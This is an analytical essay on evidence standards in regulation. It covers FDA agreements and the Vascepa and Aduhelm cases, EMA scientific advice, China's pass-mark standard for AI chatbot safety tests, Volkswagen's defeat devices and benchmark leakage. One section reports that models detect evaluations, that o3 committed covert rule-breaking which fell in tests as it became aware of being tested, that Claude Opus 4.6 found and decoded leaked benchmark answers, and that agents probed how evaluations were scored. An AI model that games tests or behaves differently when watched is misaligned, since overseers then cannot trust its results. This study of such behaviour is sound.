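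- AIM-HIGH tested niacin, a vitamin that lowers triglycerides at high doses. Its organisers stopped it early, in May 2011, because niacin was not preventing heart attacks or strokes when added to a statin.
- HPS2-THRIVE, completed in 2012, tested niacin with a second drug that reduces its side effects. The combination did not significantly reduce major vascular events, and it caused more serious side effects.

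Amarin applied for approval in February 2013. On 16 October the FDA asked an advisory committee of outside experts whether the improvements in ANCHOR were likely to mean fewer heart attacks. The committee voted nine to two against approving the new use before REDUCE-IT was finished. Thirteen days later the FDA withdrew the agreement.

BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reported that Amarin's shares fell 15% in after-hours trading when the company disclosed the decision. They fell another 24% in January 2014 when the responsible FDA division refused to restore the agreement, according to BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014). Amarin appealed to more senior officials and lost each time, most recently in September 2014. In April 2015 the FDA rejected the application itself and told the company that REDUCE-IT could supply the missing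 evidence.

Amarin has a strong argument that the FDA already knew in 2009 that the link between triglycerides and heart attacks was unproven, since that is why the agency demanded REDUCE-IT. In May 2010, two months after ACCORD-Lipid was published, the two sides amended the agreement and the FDA accepted the endpoint again. The agency then judged ANCHOR by whether Vascepa prevented heart attacks, which the trial was not designed to test.

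The company also argues that the outside trials had little to do with Vascepa because they tested different drugs, mostly in different patients. About 74% of the people in HPS2-THRIVE had normal triglycerides, and few if any had levels above 200. Meanwhile, the FDA let the makers of fenofibrates and niacin keep marketing their drugs for the use it was denying Amarin until the day it rejected Vascepa's application, when it removed that use from their labels.

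The FDA replied that the evidence had changed. Lowering triglycerides in these patients had always been worthwhile only if it reduced their risk of heart disease. When the agency signed the agreement, it could reasonably expect new trials to show that reduction, but they repeatedly failed to. In its 2014 decision on the appeal, the FDA relied on everything it had learned since ANCHOR began, including "reevaluation and improved understanding of the relevant scientific knowledge".

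A rough calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. A reviewer might have been 70% confident in May 2010 that lowering triglycerides in these patients would prevent heart attacks, before AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE failed. If each trial was twice as likely to fail when the idea was wrong as when it was right, the reviewer's confidence should drop to 37%. If the trials were so different from ANCHOR that this ratio was only 1.2, it should drop only to 62%. An issue known at the start can therefore still become much more serious. Most of the scientific dispute was about how much the other trials revealed about Vascepa.

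Amarin argued that the scientific issue had to amount to a public health concern, a phrase from the commitments the FDA makes in return for the fees companies pay. The agency had said repeatedly that it had no worries about Vascepa's safety. But the law mentions effectiveness as well as safety, which favours the FDA. No court settled the point in this case, because Amarin sued instead over its right to tell doctors about the ANCHOR results. A judge sided with the company in August 2015, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Amarin and FDA settle off label suit* describes the later settlement, in which the FDA agreed that Amarin could promote the unapproved use.

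The withdrawal also resembles the situation in Henry and Ottaviani's model, where a regulator is tempted to raise the standard of evidence after the company has paid for research that produced good results. Amarin was already paying for REDUCE-IT, so the FDA would get better evidence by waiting. This doesn't show that the agency acted in bad faith, but it does mean that regulators will tend to find an exit clause meant for new science most attractive when the company has already spent its money.

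REDUCE-IT finished in 2018, and Bhatt and colleagues published the result in the New England Journal of Medicine that November. They followed 8,179 patients for a median of 4.9 years. Of those taking Vascepa, 17.2% had a heart attack, a stroke or another event the trial counted, compared with 22.0% of those on placebo. In December 2019 the FDA approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk in certain high-risk patients.

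In one sense, this vindicates Amarin. If Vascepa works as well as the trial suggests, it would have prevented an event in about 4,800 of every 100,000 similar patients who went without it for five years. Doctors could already prescribe it for these patients, so the refusal didn't keep it from all of them. Critics of the trial also point out that the mineral oil in the placebo capsules may have harmed the comparison group and made Vascepa look better than it is.

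But REDUCE-IT did not show that lowering triglycerides is good evidence that a drug protects the heart. Vascepa's benefit was about the same whether or not a patient's triglycerides had fallen below 150 after a year, so the drug probably works largely in some other way. In 2022 a large trial called PROMINENT tested pemafibrate, a newer drug, in people with diabetes whose triglycerides were in the same range as in ANCHOR. It lowered their triglycerides by about a quarter but did not reduce heart attacks or strokes. If the FDA had kept accepting lower triglycerides as sufficient proof, it would have had the same grounds for approving pemafibrate as for approving Vascepa. The agency seems to have been right to stop accepting the test in 2013, even though Vascepa turned out to be beneficial. Its decisions to accept the test in 2009 and again in 2010 were weaker, because it could have made approval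 depend on REDUCE-IT from the start.

Withdrawals like this are rare. Between 1997 and 2016, the FDA's main drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements, and the FDA reports that it withdrew fewer than 1% of them, which it credits to its careful reviews. That figure makes the promise look a little safer than it is, because many drugs fail their trials, leaving the company with no use for the agreement and the FDA with no reason to withdraw it. Suppose only 300 of 1,000 agreements led to a successful trial, and the FDA withdrew nine of those. A company with a successful drug would then face a 3% risk of withdrawal, not 0.9%. The official rate also leaves out cases where the FDA kept to the agreement but rejected the drug for another reason.

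### Does early advice help?

The FDA believes that Pre-Submissions can improve applications and shorten reviews, but its guidance cites no comparison of applications with and without them. Such a comparison would be difficult because the FDA links an application to the company's earlier requests only if the cover letter mentions them. If it doesn't, the FDA may leave the device out of any future analysis of whether the programme works.

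The best-known evidence comes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union. Companies can ask it for scientific advice about planned trials. As with a Pre-Submission, they submit a plan with specific questions and get written answers, which are not legally binding on either side.

Regnstrom and colleagues (2010) examined 188 applications that the EMA's medicines committee decided, or that companies withdrew, between 2004 and 2007. The agency approved 137 (73%). For each company that had received relevant advice, the researchers checked whether its main trials followed that advice on three points: the primary endpoint, the comparison treatment and the statistical methods. Getting advice was not in itself associated with approval, but following it was. Compared with companies that had received no advice on these points, those that followed the advice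 had about 15 times the odds of approval, and those that didn't follow it had about one-sixth the odds.

For a company that would otherwise have a 70% chance of approval, multiplying the odds by 15 raises the chance to about 97%, and dividing them by six lowers it to about 28%. The 15-fold estimate is very uncertain because few companies that followed the advice failed. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 111, and at the lower end the chance of approval would be about 82%.

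Hofer and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in applications from 2008 to 2012. The EMA approved around 85% of applications whose trials followed its advice or had been acceptable to it from the start, and around 40% of those whose trials went against its advice.

Companies chose for themselves whether to follow the advice, so a gap that large may overstate the value of following it. A company with a promising drug and plenty of money can afford the larger trial or tougher comparison that the agency recommends. One with a weak drug may avoid that comparison because it expects to lose, and one short of money may have to run the cheaper trial. If so, the companies that followed the advice would have done better even without it.

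This selection effect could produce the whole gap. Suppose 60 of 100 companies have strong drugs, 40 have weak ones, and the advice makes no difference to approval. Strong drugs are approved 95% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time. If 55 companies with strong drugs follow the advice but only 10 with weak drugs do, the approval rates would be as follows.

| | Strong drugs | Weak drugs | Approval rate |
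|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 55 | 10 | 85% |
| Did not follow it | 5 | 30 | 39% |

The sorting in this example is extreme, so selection probably doesn't explain everything. Advice plausibly helps too, because a company that has picked the wrong endpoint can fix it only if it learns of the mistake before the trial. But the European figures can't show how much of the gap comes from such corrections.

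Regnstrom and colleagues adjusted for company size because larger companies won approval more often. This accounts for some of the difference in money and experience, but companies of the same size can still have very different drugs. The researchers also had to judge compliance with the agency's advice after the outcomes were on record. In borderline cases, knowing that the agency had rejected a drug could make its trial look less faithful to the advice.

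The advantage disappeared when all companies that asked for advice were compared with all those that didn't, regardless of whether they followed it. This comparison is also imperfect, because companies may be more likely to ask when a drug is unusual or its trial is hard to design. If they start with worse prospects, advice might raise their chances to the average without the figures showing any benefit. Companies that give up on a drug after discouraging advice never apply, so neither study includes them, although saving them the cost of a hopeless trial may be one of the most useful effects of advice.

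A randomised comparison would deal with most of these problems. An agency could offer quicker or cheaper advice to a random half of the companies planning trials, then compare all the companies that got the offer, including those that declined it, with the rest. It would need to count abandoned projects as well as applications.

It would also need a better measure of success than approval. The EMA both gives the advice and, through the same committee, assesses the application, so a company that follows the advice is partly supplying the evidence its assessors asked for. That makes approval more predictable, which helps companies, but it doesn't show that patients get better medicines. An agency could score perfectly on this measure by giving lenient advice and then approving every company that followed it.

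## How do fixed AI test protocols work, and can developers tune their systems to them?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China can look up much of the safety test in advance. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect in November 2025, specifies how many questions to put to the model and what share of its answers must be safe. The EU's AI Act has no such pass marks. The Chinese standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024 usually cited as TC260-003.

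### Thirty-one risks and three pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of the state, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and answers that don't help the user, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

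Nothing on the list deals specifically with hacking or biological weapons. TC260-003 mentioned such dangers, but the 2024 draft of the national standard left them out, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer on Chinese AI policy.

The developer writes its own questions, in three banks, and then tests the model on a random sample from each.

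| What the test measures | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90% safe in each check |
| Refusing when it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Answering when it should | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test is there because a model that refused everything would pass the other two. Its questions cover 13 topics, including Chinese history, ethnicity and health, with at least 20 questions on each. The test catches models that refuse too many questions overall, but it can miss one that refuses every question on a single topic. If 20 of the 500 questions are about history, a model that refuses all of those but no others has a refusal rate of about 4% and will usually pass.

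The rules also cover training data. A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of the content it samples from that source is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 training items, at least 96% must be acceptable. The developer must reassess the model after an important update.

The standard sets the test's size, subjects and pass marks, but the company being tested chooses the questions. Two chatbots that both score 92% may therefore have taken quite different tests.

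### From the standard to a public launch

The "T" in the standard's number marks it as a recommendation. The legal duty to apply for a security assessment comes from China's 2023 rules on generative AI. An early draft of the rules would have required every provider to apply before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final version limits the duty to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which in practice includes the usual public chatbots. These services must also file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and supporting this filing is one of the purposes listed in the standard's introduction.

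In China, a company sends the regulator its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. Officials then run their own tests. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes this process, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The company gives provincial officials test accounts before launch, and may have to retrain the model several times until they are satisfied. The officials don't publish their tests. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again.

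Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to registration or licensing. If officials can keep a model offline until its answers satisfy them, the process is in effect approval regulation, and part of the evidence standard is negotiated. The published figures also seem to be a minimum. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to aim for a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%, because provincial officials often wanted more than the draft standard required. A press report reproduced in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) put the regulator's demand at 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

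By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, up from 190 in August 2024. Another 955 applications that run on an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration, according to a notice from the regulator, 国家网信办 (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). By Kaplow's reasoning, writing a test once is likely to be worth the effort at that volume. The regulator lists only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

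### What can a pass show?

A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to tell a good model from a terrible one, but too small to separate models close to the pass mark. Suppose 89% of a model's answers are safe and the pass mark is 90%. A random sample of 1,000 will contain 890 safe answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the model will reach 900 and pass about one time in six.

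One remedy is to apply the pass mark to the lower confidence bound, as the FDA does for glucose sensors. To be 95% confident that the true share exceeds 90%, a developer would need 916 safe answers instead of 900. The table shows the chance of passing under each rule.

| True share of safe answers | Chance of passing with 900 | Chance of passing with 916 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 0.4% |
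| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |

The stricter rule nearly eliminates lucky passes, but it fails a model with a true rate of 92% almost a third of the time. Only a larger sample would reduce both errors.

These figures assume that the 1,000 questions come from a very large pool. If the bank has only the minimum 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of them, so luck affects the score less. For a model that would score 89% on the whole bank and always gives the same answer to the same question, the chance of passing falls to about one in eleven. But the developer wrote those 2,000 questions, and they may be easier than what the public asks.

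Requiring both a human and a software check helps if each uses its own sample. The 89% model would pass two independent checks about 3% of the time. If both checks use the same thousand answers and the graders agree, its chance of passing both is still one in six. If the developer can also retry in private, ten draws raise its chance to 84%.

The graders also make mistakes. In September 2026 a Shanghai testing centre opened a public platform that checks models for illegal content, bias and factual errors. The city's announcement, 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026), reports that the platform is at least 95% accurate in judging rule-breaking output. A 5% error rate can change whether a model meets a 90% pass mark. If a grader's only mistake is to clear unsafe answers that make up 5% of the total, a model whose answers are 85% safe scores 90%. If the grader instead misjudges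 5% of safe answers and 5% of unsafe ones, about 94% of a model's answers must be safe for it to score 90%.

An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each political and discrimination risk but only 20 on each of the others, such as endangering someone's physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model that gave dangerous answers to all 20 questions on one of these other risks and safe answers to the rest would score about 99%. A separate pass mark for each risk would catch this, though 20 questions are too few to measure any risk precisely.

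A perfect test score only puts an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate. If a model gives no unsafe answers in 3,000 independent trials, its failure rate could still be nearly 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. In general, zero failures in *n* independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a service that answers ten million questions a day would give 10,000 unsafe answers daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million independent trials with no failures. Asking the same question in 3,000 slightly different ways gives much less information than 3,000 independent trials.

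The Chinese standard's 90% mark applies to the model's raw output. A finished service also filters users' questions and the model's answers, so the public should see fewer unsafe answers than the test suggests. These filters are especially important because the test doesn't require anyone to try to trick the model into a bad answer, as Bit Wise points out about the draft.

### When tuning helps and when it cheats

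The standard openly encourages tuning. One of its suggested safety measures is for developers to build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model and then test again. Its method for testing the model's output doesn't require the final test to use different questions. The Shanghai platform likewise gives developers suggestions for improving the model along with their results.

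This kind of tuning can be what a regulator wants. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, introduced a crash test that hit only the driver's-side edge of a car's front. Manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for protecting drivers. Only one did well enough to earn the same rating for protecting passengers. The test had made drivers safer but had helped many of their passengers much less.

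Volkswagen tuned its diesel cars to emissions tests in a way that brought the public almost no benefit. In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds, and nobody steers. Software in Volkswagen's cars detected the test from clues such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure, and then ran the emissions controls in full. In normal driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

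Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on public roads with portable instruments on board. Thompson and colleagues (2014) measured emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit from one Volkswagen and 5 to 20 times the limit from another, while a BMW in the same study mostly stayed within it. The researchers could find the excess emissions without finding the software because they measured the cars in conditions that the software didn't detect as a test.

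Carmakers could also legally widen the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Under Europe's old test for carbon dioxide, they could use a fully charged battery and leave out heavy optional equipment. In the *From Laboratory to Road* series from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, Tietge and colleagues compared official figures with fuel use reported by drivers and other sources. They found that real emissions from new cars were about 8% above the official figures in 2001 and 39% above them in 2017. The official figures could have become misleading even if almost none of those cars contained a defeat device.

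Europe began replacing the test in 2017. The gap for new cars in Germany fell to about 8% in 2018, but Dornoff and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, found that it had grown to 14% by 2022. Replacing a test therefore works for a while, but figures from the new test aren't directly comparable with those from the old one.

Europe added a test on the open road for nitrogen oxides. A car's software has a much harder time detecting this test than a laboratory one, but traffic, weather and portable instruments all make the results vary more. The EU therefore initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. A realistic test may thus need a looser pass mark to avoid failing good products by accident.

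### Leaked questions

An AI model can score well on a test because its training data included the answers. Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, which may include published test questions, so this can happen unintentionally.

SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems, was for a time the main measure of how well models could fix bugs. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam asked models to name the file that needed fixing from a description of the problem, without seeing the code. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark, but at most 53% of the time for software projects outside it. The gap suggests memorisation but doesn't measure it exactly, because some projects may have more predictable file names. OpenAI found more direct evidence in February 2026, when it stopped using the benchmark.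 Every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions from memory.

A modest leak can matter if a model is near the pass mark. Suppose a model answers 86% of new questions safely but has learned perfect answers to 30% of the test. Its expected score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.86, or 90.2%, so it passes more often than not.

In the Chinese system, the developer writes the questions, so it has them from the start. The safeguard is that officials also run unpublished tests. Holding back questions is the most direct way to deal with leaks, and the classified US benchmark takes secrecy further. But secrecy makes bad questions harder to find, because a company that fails a secret test can't check whether the test was wrong. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its models often failed, it found that at least 59% had faulty tests, some of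 which rejected correct solutions.

Publishing only part of the test is a compromise. A much higher score on the public questions than on the secret ones suggests that the model has learned the public ones. This comparison works only when the gap is large. With about 100 public questions, 400 secret ones, and scores around 95%, chance can easily produce a difference of four percentage points.

Replacing test questions regularly limits how long a leaked question stays useful. China's standard requires developers to update their question banks at least once a month. Europe's harmonised standards take much longer to revise, so they are more likely to become outdated. But frequent replacement makes results harder to compare over time, since a model that passed in January and one that passed in June answered different questions. Testers can repeat some old questions to link the two sets of scores,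 but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming it to, since tests often contain oddly neat scenarios or opportunities to misbehave that seem too convenient.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 conversations and tasks from 61 datasets. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. This shows that a model can recognise many tests when asked to, but not that it behaves differently in them.

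Later that year, Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models not to deceive people or secretly break rules (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). In their tests, the rate of such covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. It is hard to say how much, because the measurements come from the same kind of test that the models had begun to recognise.

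A model can also recognise a test and then find its answers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model came across leaked answers on the web for nine of the 1,266 problems in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. In two others, the model worked out which test it was taking, then found and decoded the answers. Eleven problems barely change the BrowseComp score, but that many might distort the result of a safety test with a very low permitted failure rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, found in August 2026 that AI agents had tried to learn how an evaluation was scored.

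The obvious response is to make tests look more like ordinary use. A tester can replay real conversations up to the point where the model has to answer, or give the model a working copy of the software it would use in practice. Such tests are harder to publish, because the conversations may contain private information and the software may belong to a customer. They are also harder to standardise, since a test built from one company's conversations won't suit a rival whose customers ask for different things.

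### Right once or right every time

A model can also pass a test without being tuned to it and still be unreliable, because most tests ask each question only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers required models to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average fell to 86%, with individual models scoring between 80.5% and 92.4%.

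Part of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies to users. If a chatbot answers a dangerous question safely 97% of the time, someone who asks ten times has about a 26% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, even though the model would pass a test with a 90% threshold.

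Each family was also deliberately built from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The test measures correct answers to elementary problems, and 73% of the mistakes involved visual perception, so it doesn't show that safety behaviour is equally inconsistent. It does show that two scores from the same questions can give very different impressions of a model. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

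Variants also make a test harder to memorise. A developer that has trained a model on one picture of coffee mugs gains little if the real test uses another. Kelly and colleagues also published only about 20% of their questions. A regulator could generate new variants for every applicant, but they would have to be equally difficult. If one version lowers a model's true score from 91% to 89%, the model's chance of passing China's 1,000-question test drops from 88% to 17%. The regulator could first try the variants on several existing models and adjust the marks for difficulty, but this would reveal some of the questions to the companies that run those models.

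### Testing in use

Even a good test ends before the public uses the system. In 2026, China's police inspected AI models and services that had already completed the filing. *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, gives the findings of the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau. The bureau found that most operators were still focused on getting the model to say fewer wrong things, and lacked verifiable controls over what happened to its output and data. It said the most common kind of false compliance was to buy security equipment without using it, or to announce rules without enforcing them. It described filing as an entry procedure and "not proof of safety".

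This is roughly what one would expect if companies focused on what the entry test measures. It isn't proof, because the bureau gave no figures and had no comparison group of companies that had never faced the test. A wider campaign by the internet regulator had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That total doesn't separate products that had passed the test from those that had avoided it.

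Inspections after launch can find problems that no question bank contains, and if inspectors sample ordinary traffic, there is no separate test that the model could detect. But people have already received any unsafe answers by the time inspectors find them. Inspectors also need access to private conversations, which they can't publish for others to check, and the results are hard to compare between companies. A homework helper and a medical chatbot might each give one unsafe answer in 1,000, but their users ask about different things, and an unsafe answer could do far more harm to a patient.

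## Does case-by-case agreement let developers lower the bar?

A regulator that works out each test with the developer can ask about hazards that a fixed test would miss, but it also spends months in private with a company that badly wants to pass. Economists have long worried about companies' influence over their regulators. In the classic statement of this concern, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. A company with $1 billion riding on a decision will pay for lawyers, experts and lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write a letter about it if it costs 300 million people $4 each.

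Stigler's examples mostly involved companies keeping rivals out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a new major airline since 1938. So capture can push an evidence standard up as well as down. Once the maker of the insulin-dosing model has passed, it might welcome a rule that the next company must run a trial no start-up can afford. But while it is negotiating over its own product, it wants a lower standard.

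On this theory, almost any decision that pleases a company can look like capture. Carpenter and Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture has to set out what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. They also have to show that the industry deliberately sought the change and could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if the regulation still does some good but less than it should. A private meeting or a former regulator's new job may justify a closer look, but neither meets this test.

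### How a negotiation could go wrong

The regulator depends on the company for information. The maker of the dosing model may have run it on a million patient records and know exactly where it fails. It can propose a trial on wards where the model does well, without lying. In the FDA's Pre-Submission procedure, the company even chooses the questions. An AI developer may have a bigger advantage, because it controls access to the model and often understands it far better than anyone in government.

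Repeated private contact can change how reviewers think. People who meet every week to solve a problem tend to start seeing it the same way, and neither the patients who might be harmed nor the company's rivals are at the meetings to object. The legal scholar James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls a version of this "cultural capture". Reviewers who helped design the trial, or told their superiors that the drug was promising, can also become committed to the product, because refusing it would mean admitting they were wrong.

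A more familiar worry is that reviewers may go easy on companies they hope to work for. Bien and Prasad (2016) traced 26 cancer-drug reviewers who had left the FDA and found that 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. But companies may also want to hire reviewers who are known to be demanding and who know what the agency will object to, so the prospect of a job could make reviewers either more lenient or stricter.

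Companies' fees pay for most of the FDA's work on drug reviews. A company owes its application fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, so the fee itself gives the agency no reason to approve it. But the agency renegotiates the whole fee programme with the industry every five years, which gives it a reason to keep the industry content. These conflicts of interest aren't unique to negotiated standards, since the people who write a common test can also take industry jobs or depend on industry money.

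### Aduhelm

Biogen's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015, Biogen began two large, identical trials to test whether this slowed the disease. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. When data that arrived afterwards were included, only one of the trials showed slower decline.

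Much of what is public about the next two years comes from *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report for which staff of the House Oversight and Reform Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents. In May 2019, Biogen's head of research discussed the results with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. At a formal meeting in June, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

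Over the following year, Biogen and the FDA had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, or more than two a week. (The committees' breakdown adds up to 118.) Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the FDA. The committees found no official record of 66 of the calls and email exchanges.

In September 2019 the FDA's statistical reviewer told colleagues that the data did not amount to substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, the working group stopped inviting the agency's statisticians. Dunn had meanwhile described the more successful trial as possibly "a home run".

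In November 2020 the FDA put Biogen's application to an advisory committee of outside experts. The agency and the company normally write separate briefings so that committee members can compare them. This time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments. FDA staff once asked Biogen to move a paragraph the staff had written into the company's section. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

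The committee still wasn't persuaded. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, reports the votes in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025).

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the positive trial, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
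| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can the positive trial serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

On 7 April 2021 an internal council of senior FDA experts also reacted unfavourably. Until then, the agency had been considering ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. Within three weeks it switched to accelerated approval, which accepts a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The surrogate was the reduction in plaques, the only result that had any real support from the advisory committee.

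Neither the committee nor the council considered that route. Dunn had told the committee in November that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate for whether the drug worked, and the agency's 2018 guidance said the evidence for doing so was not reliable enough. The head of the statistics office opposed any approval, but most senior officials involved supported it. The FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June and gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish a trial to confirm whether it helped patients.

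In Tetenov's terms, Biogen stood to gain far more from approval than another attempt would cost. It thought annual sales might peak at $18 billion, so even a 1% chance of one such year was worth $180 million in expected revenue. It had already paid for the trials, and reanalysing the data cost little by comparison.

Three members of the advisory committee resigned. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and then halved the price, but several large hospitals refused to use it. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Sales in 2021 were $3 million. In 2024 Biogen discontinued the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody will probably ever find out whether it worked.

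The FDA's internal review concluded that the contacts before the application were appropriate because patients had so few treatments, but accepted that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint briefing was a mistake. The agency told Congress that it was its job "to frequently interact with companies" so that it has the information it needs (Fortune, 2022). This reasonably explains the number of meetings, but not why the people who disagreed stopped getting invitations.

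The FDA also defended its decision on scientific grounds. It told Congress that it had relied on results from Aduhelm and two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, some of which weren't available when the committee voted. Two years later, a large trial confirmed that lecanemab benefits patients, and in 2024 donanemab won ordinary approval too. So plaque removal turned out to be a better guide to patient benefit than the committee had reason to think. But this doesn't make Aduhelm's own evidence any stronger, and the FDA could have shown the committee the new results and asked again.

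The decision only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test. There is a good case that the public interest required better evidence, and the decision clearly suited Biogen, but it is harder to show that Biogen caused the decision. FDA officials, not the company, appear to have started the switch to accelerated approval. In June 2020 they also suggested a label for Alzheimer's patients in general, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. Some Biogen managers feared that such a broad label would damage the company's credibility, but an internal document recorded "NO plan to push back". Patients were also pressing for a drug. These facts fit a shared commitment to the drug by Biogen and the FDA better than they fit a company pressuring a reluctant agency, though patients and insurers would have faced the same bill either way.

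### Was it an exception?

The inspector general's staff looked for similar problems in 24 of the 278 drugs that had received accelerated approval by the end of 2021. They found them in three, including Aduhelm, and called these outliers. The sample can't show how common such cases are, because the staff picked ten of the drugs after interviewees raised concerns about them and chose only the other 14 at random. Even if none of those 14 had such problems, nearly one in five of the remaining drugs could have them.

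One of the other two was eteplirsen, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The FDA's reviewers concluded that the drug raised levels of a missing muscle protein too little to matter, and an advisory committee voted eight to six that the evidence fell short. The director of the FDA's drug centre overruled the reviewers, arguing in part that without approval the company would run out of money to study this drug and others like it.

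In McClellan's model, the regulator lowers the bar after disappointing results for much the same reason, but the concession keeps research going until the regulator has enough evidence to decide. Here the FDA approved the drug first, in 2016, and eight years later the confirmatory trial had still not shown that it worked.

The FDA also extended the concession to other drugs. Between 2019 and 2021 it approved three more for the same disease, based on similar changes in the same protein. A reviewer of one of them didn't think the evidence was clear enough but felt bound by the earlier approvals. An exception for one company had become something close to a prescribed standard, and a low one, that nobody had deliberately written.

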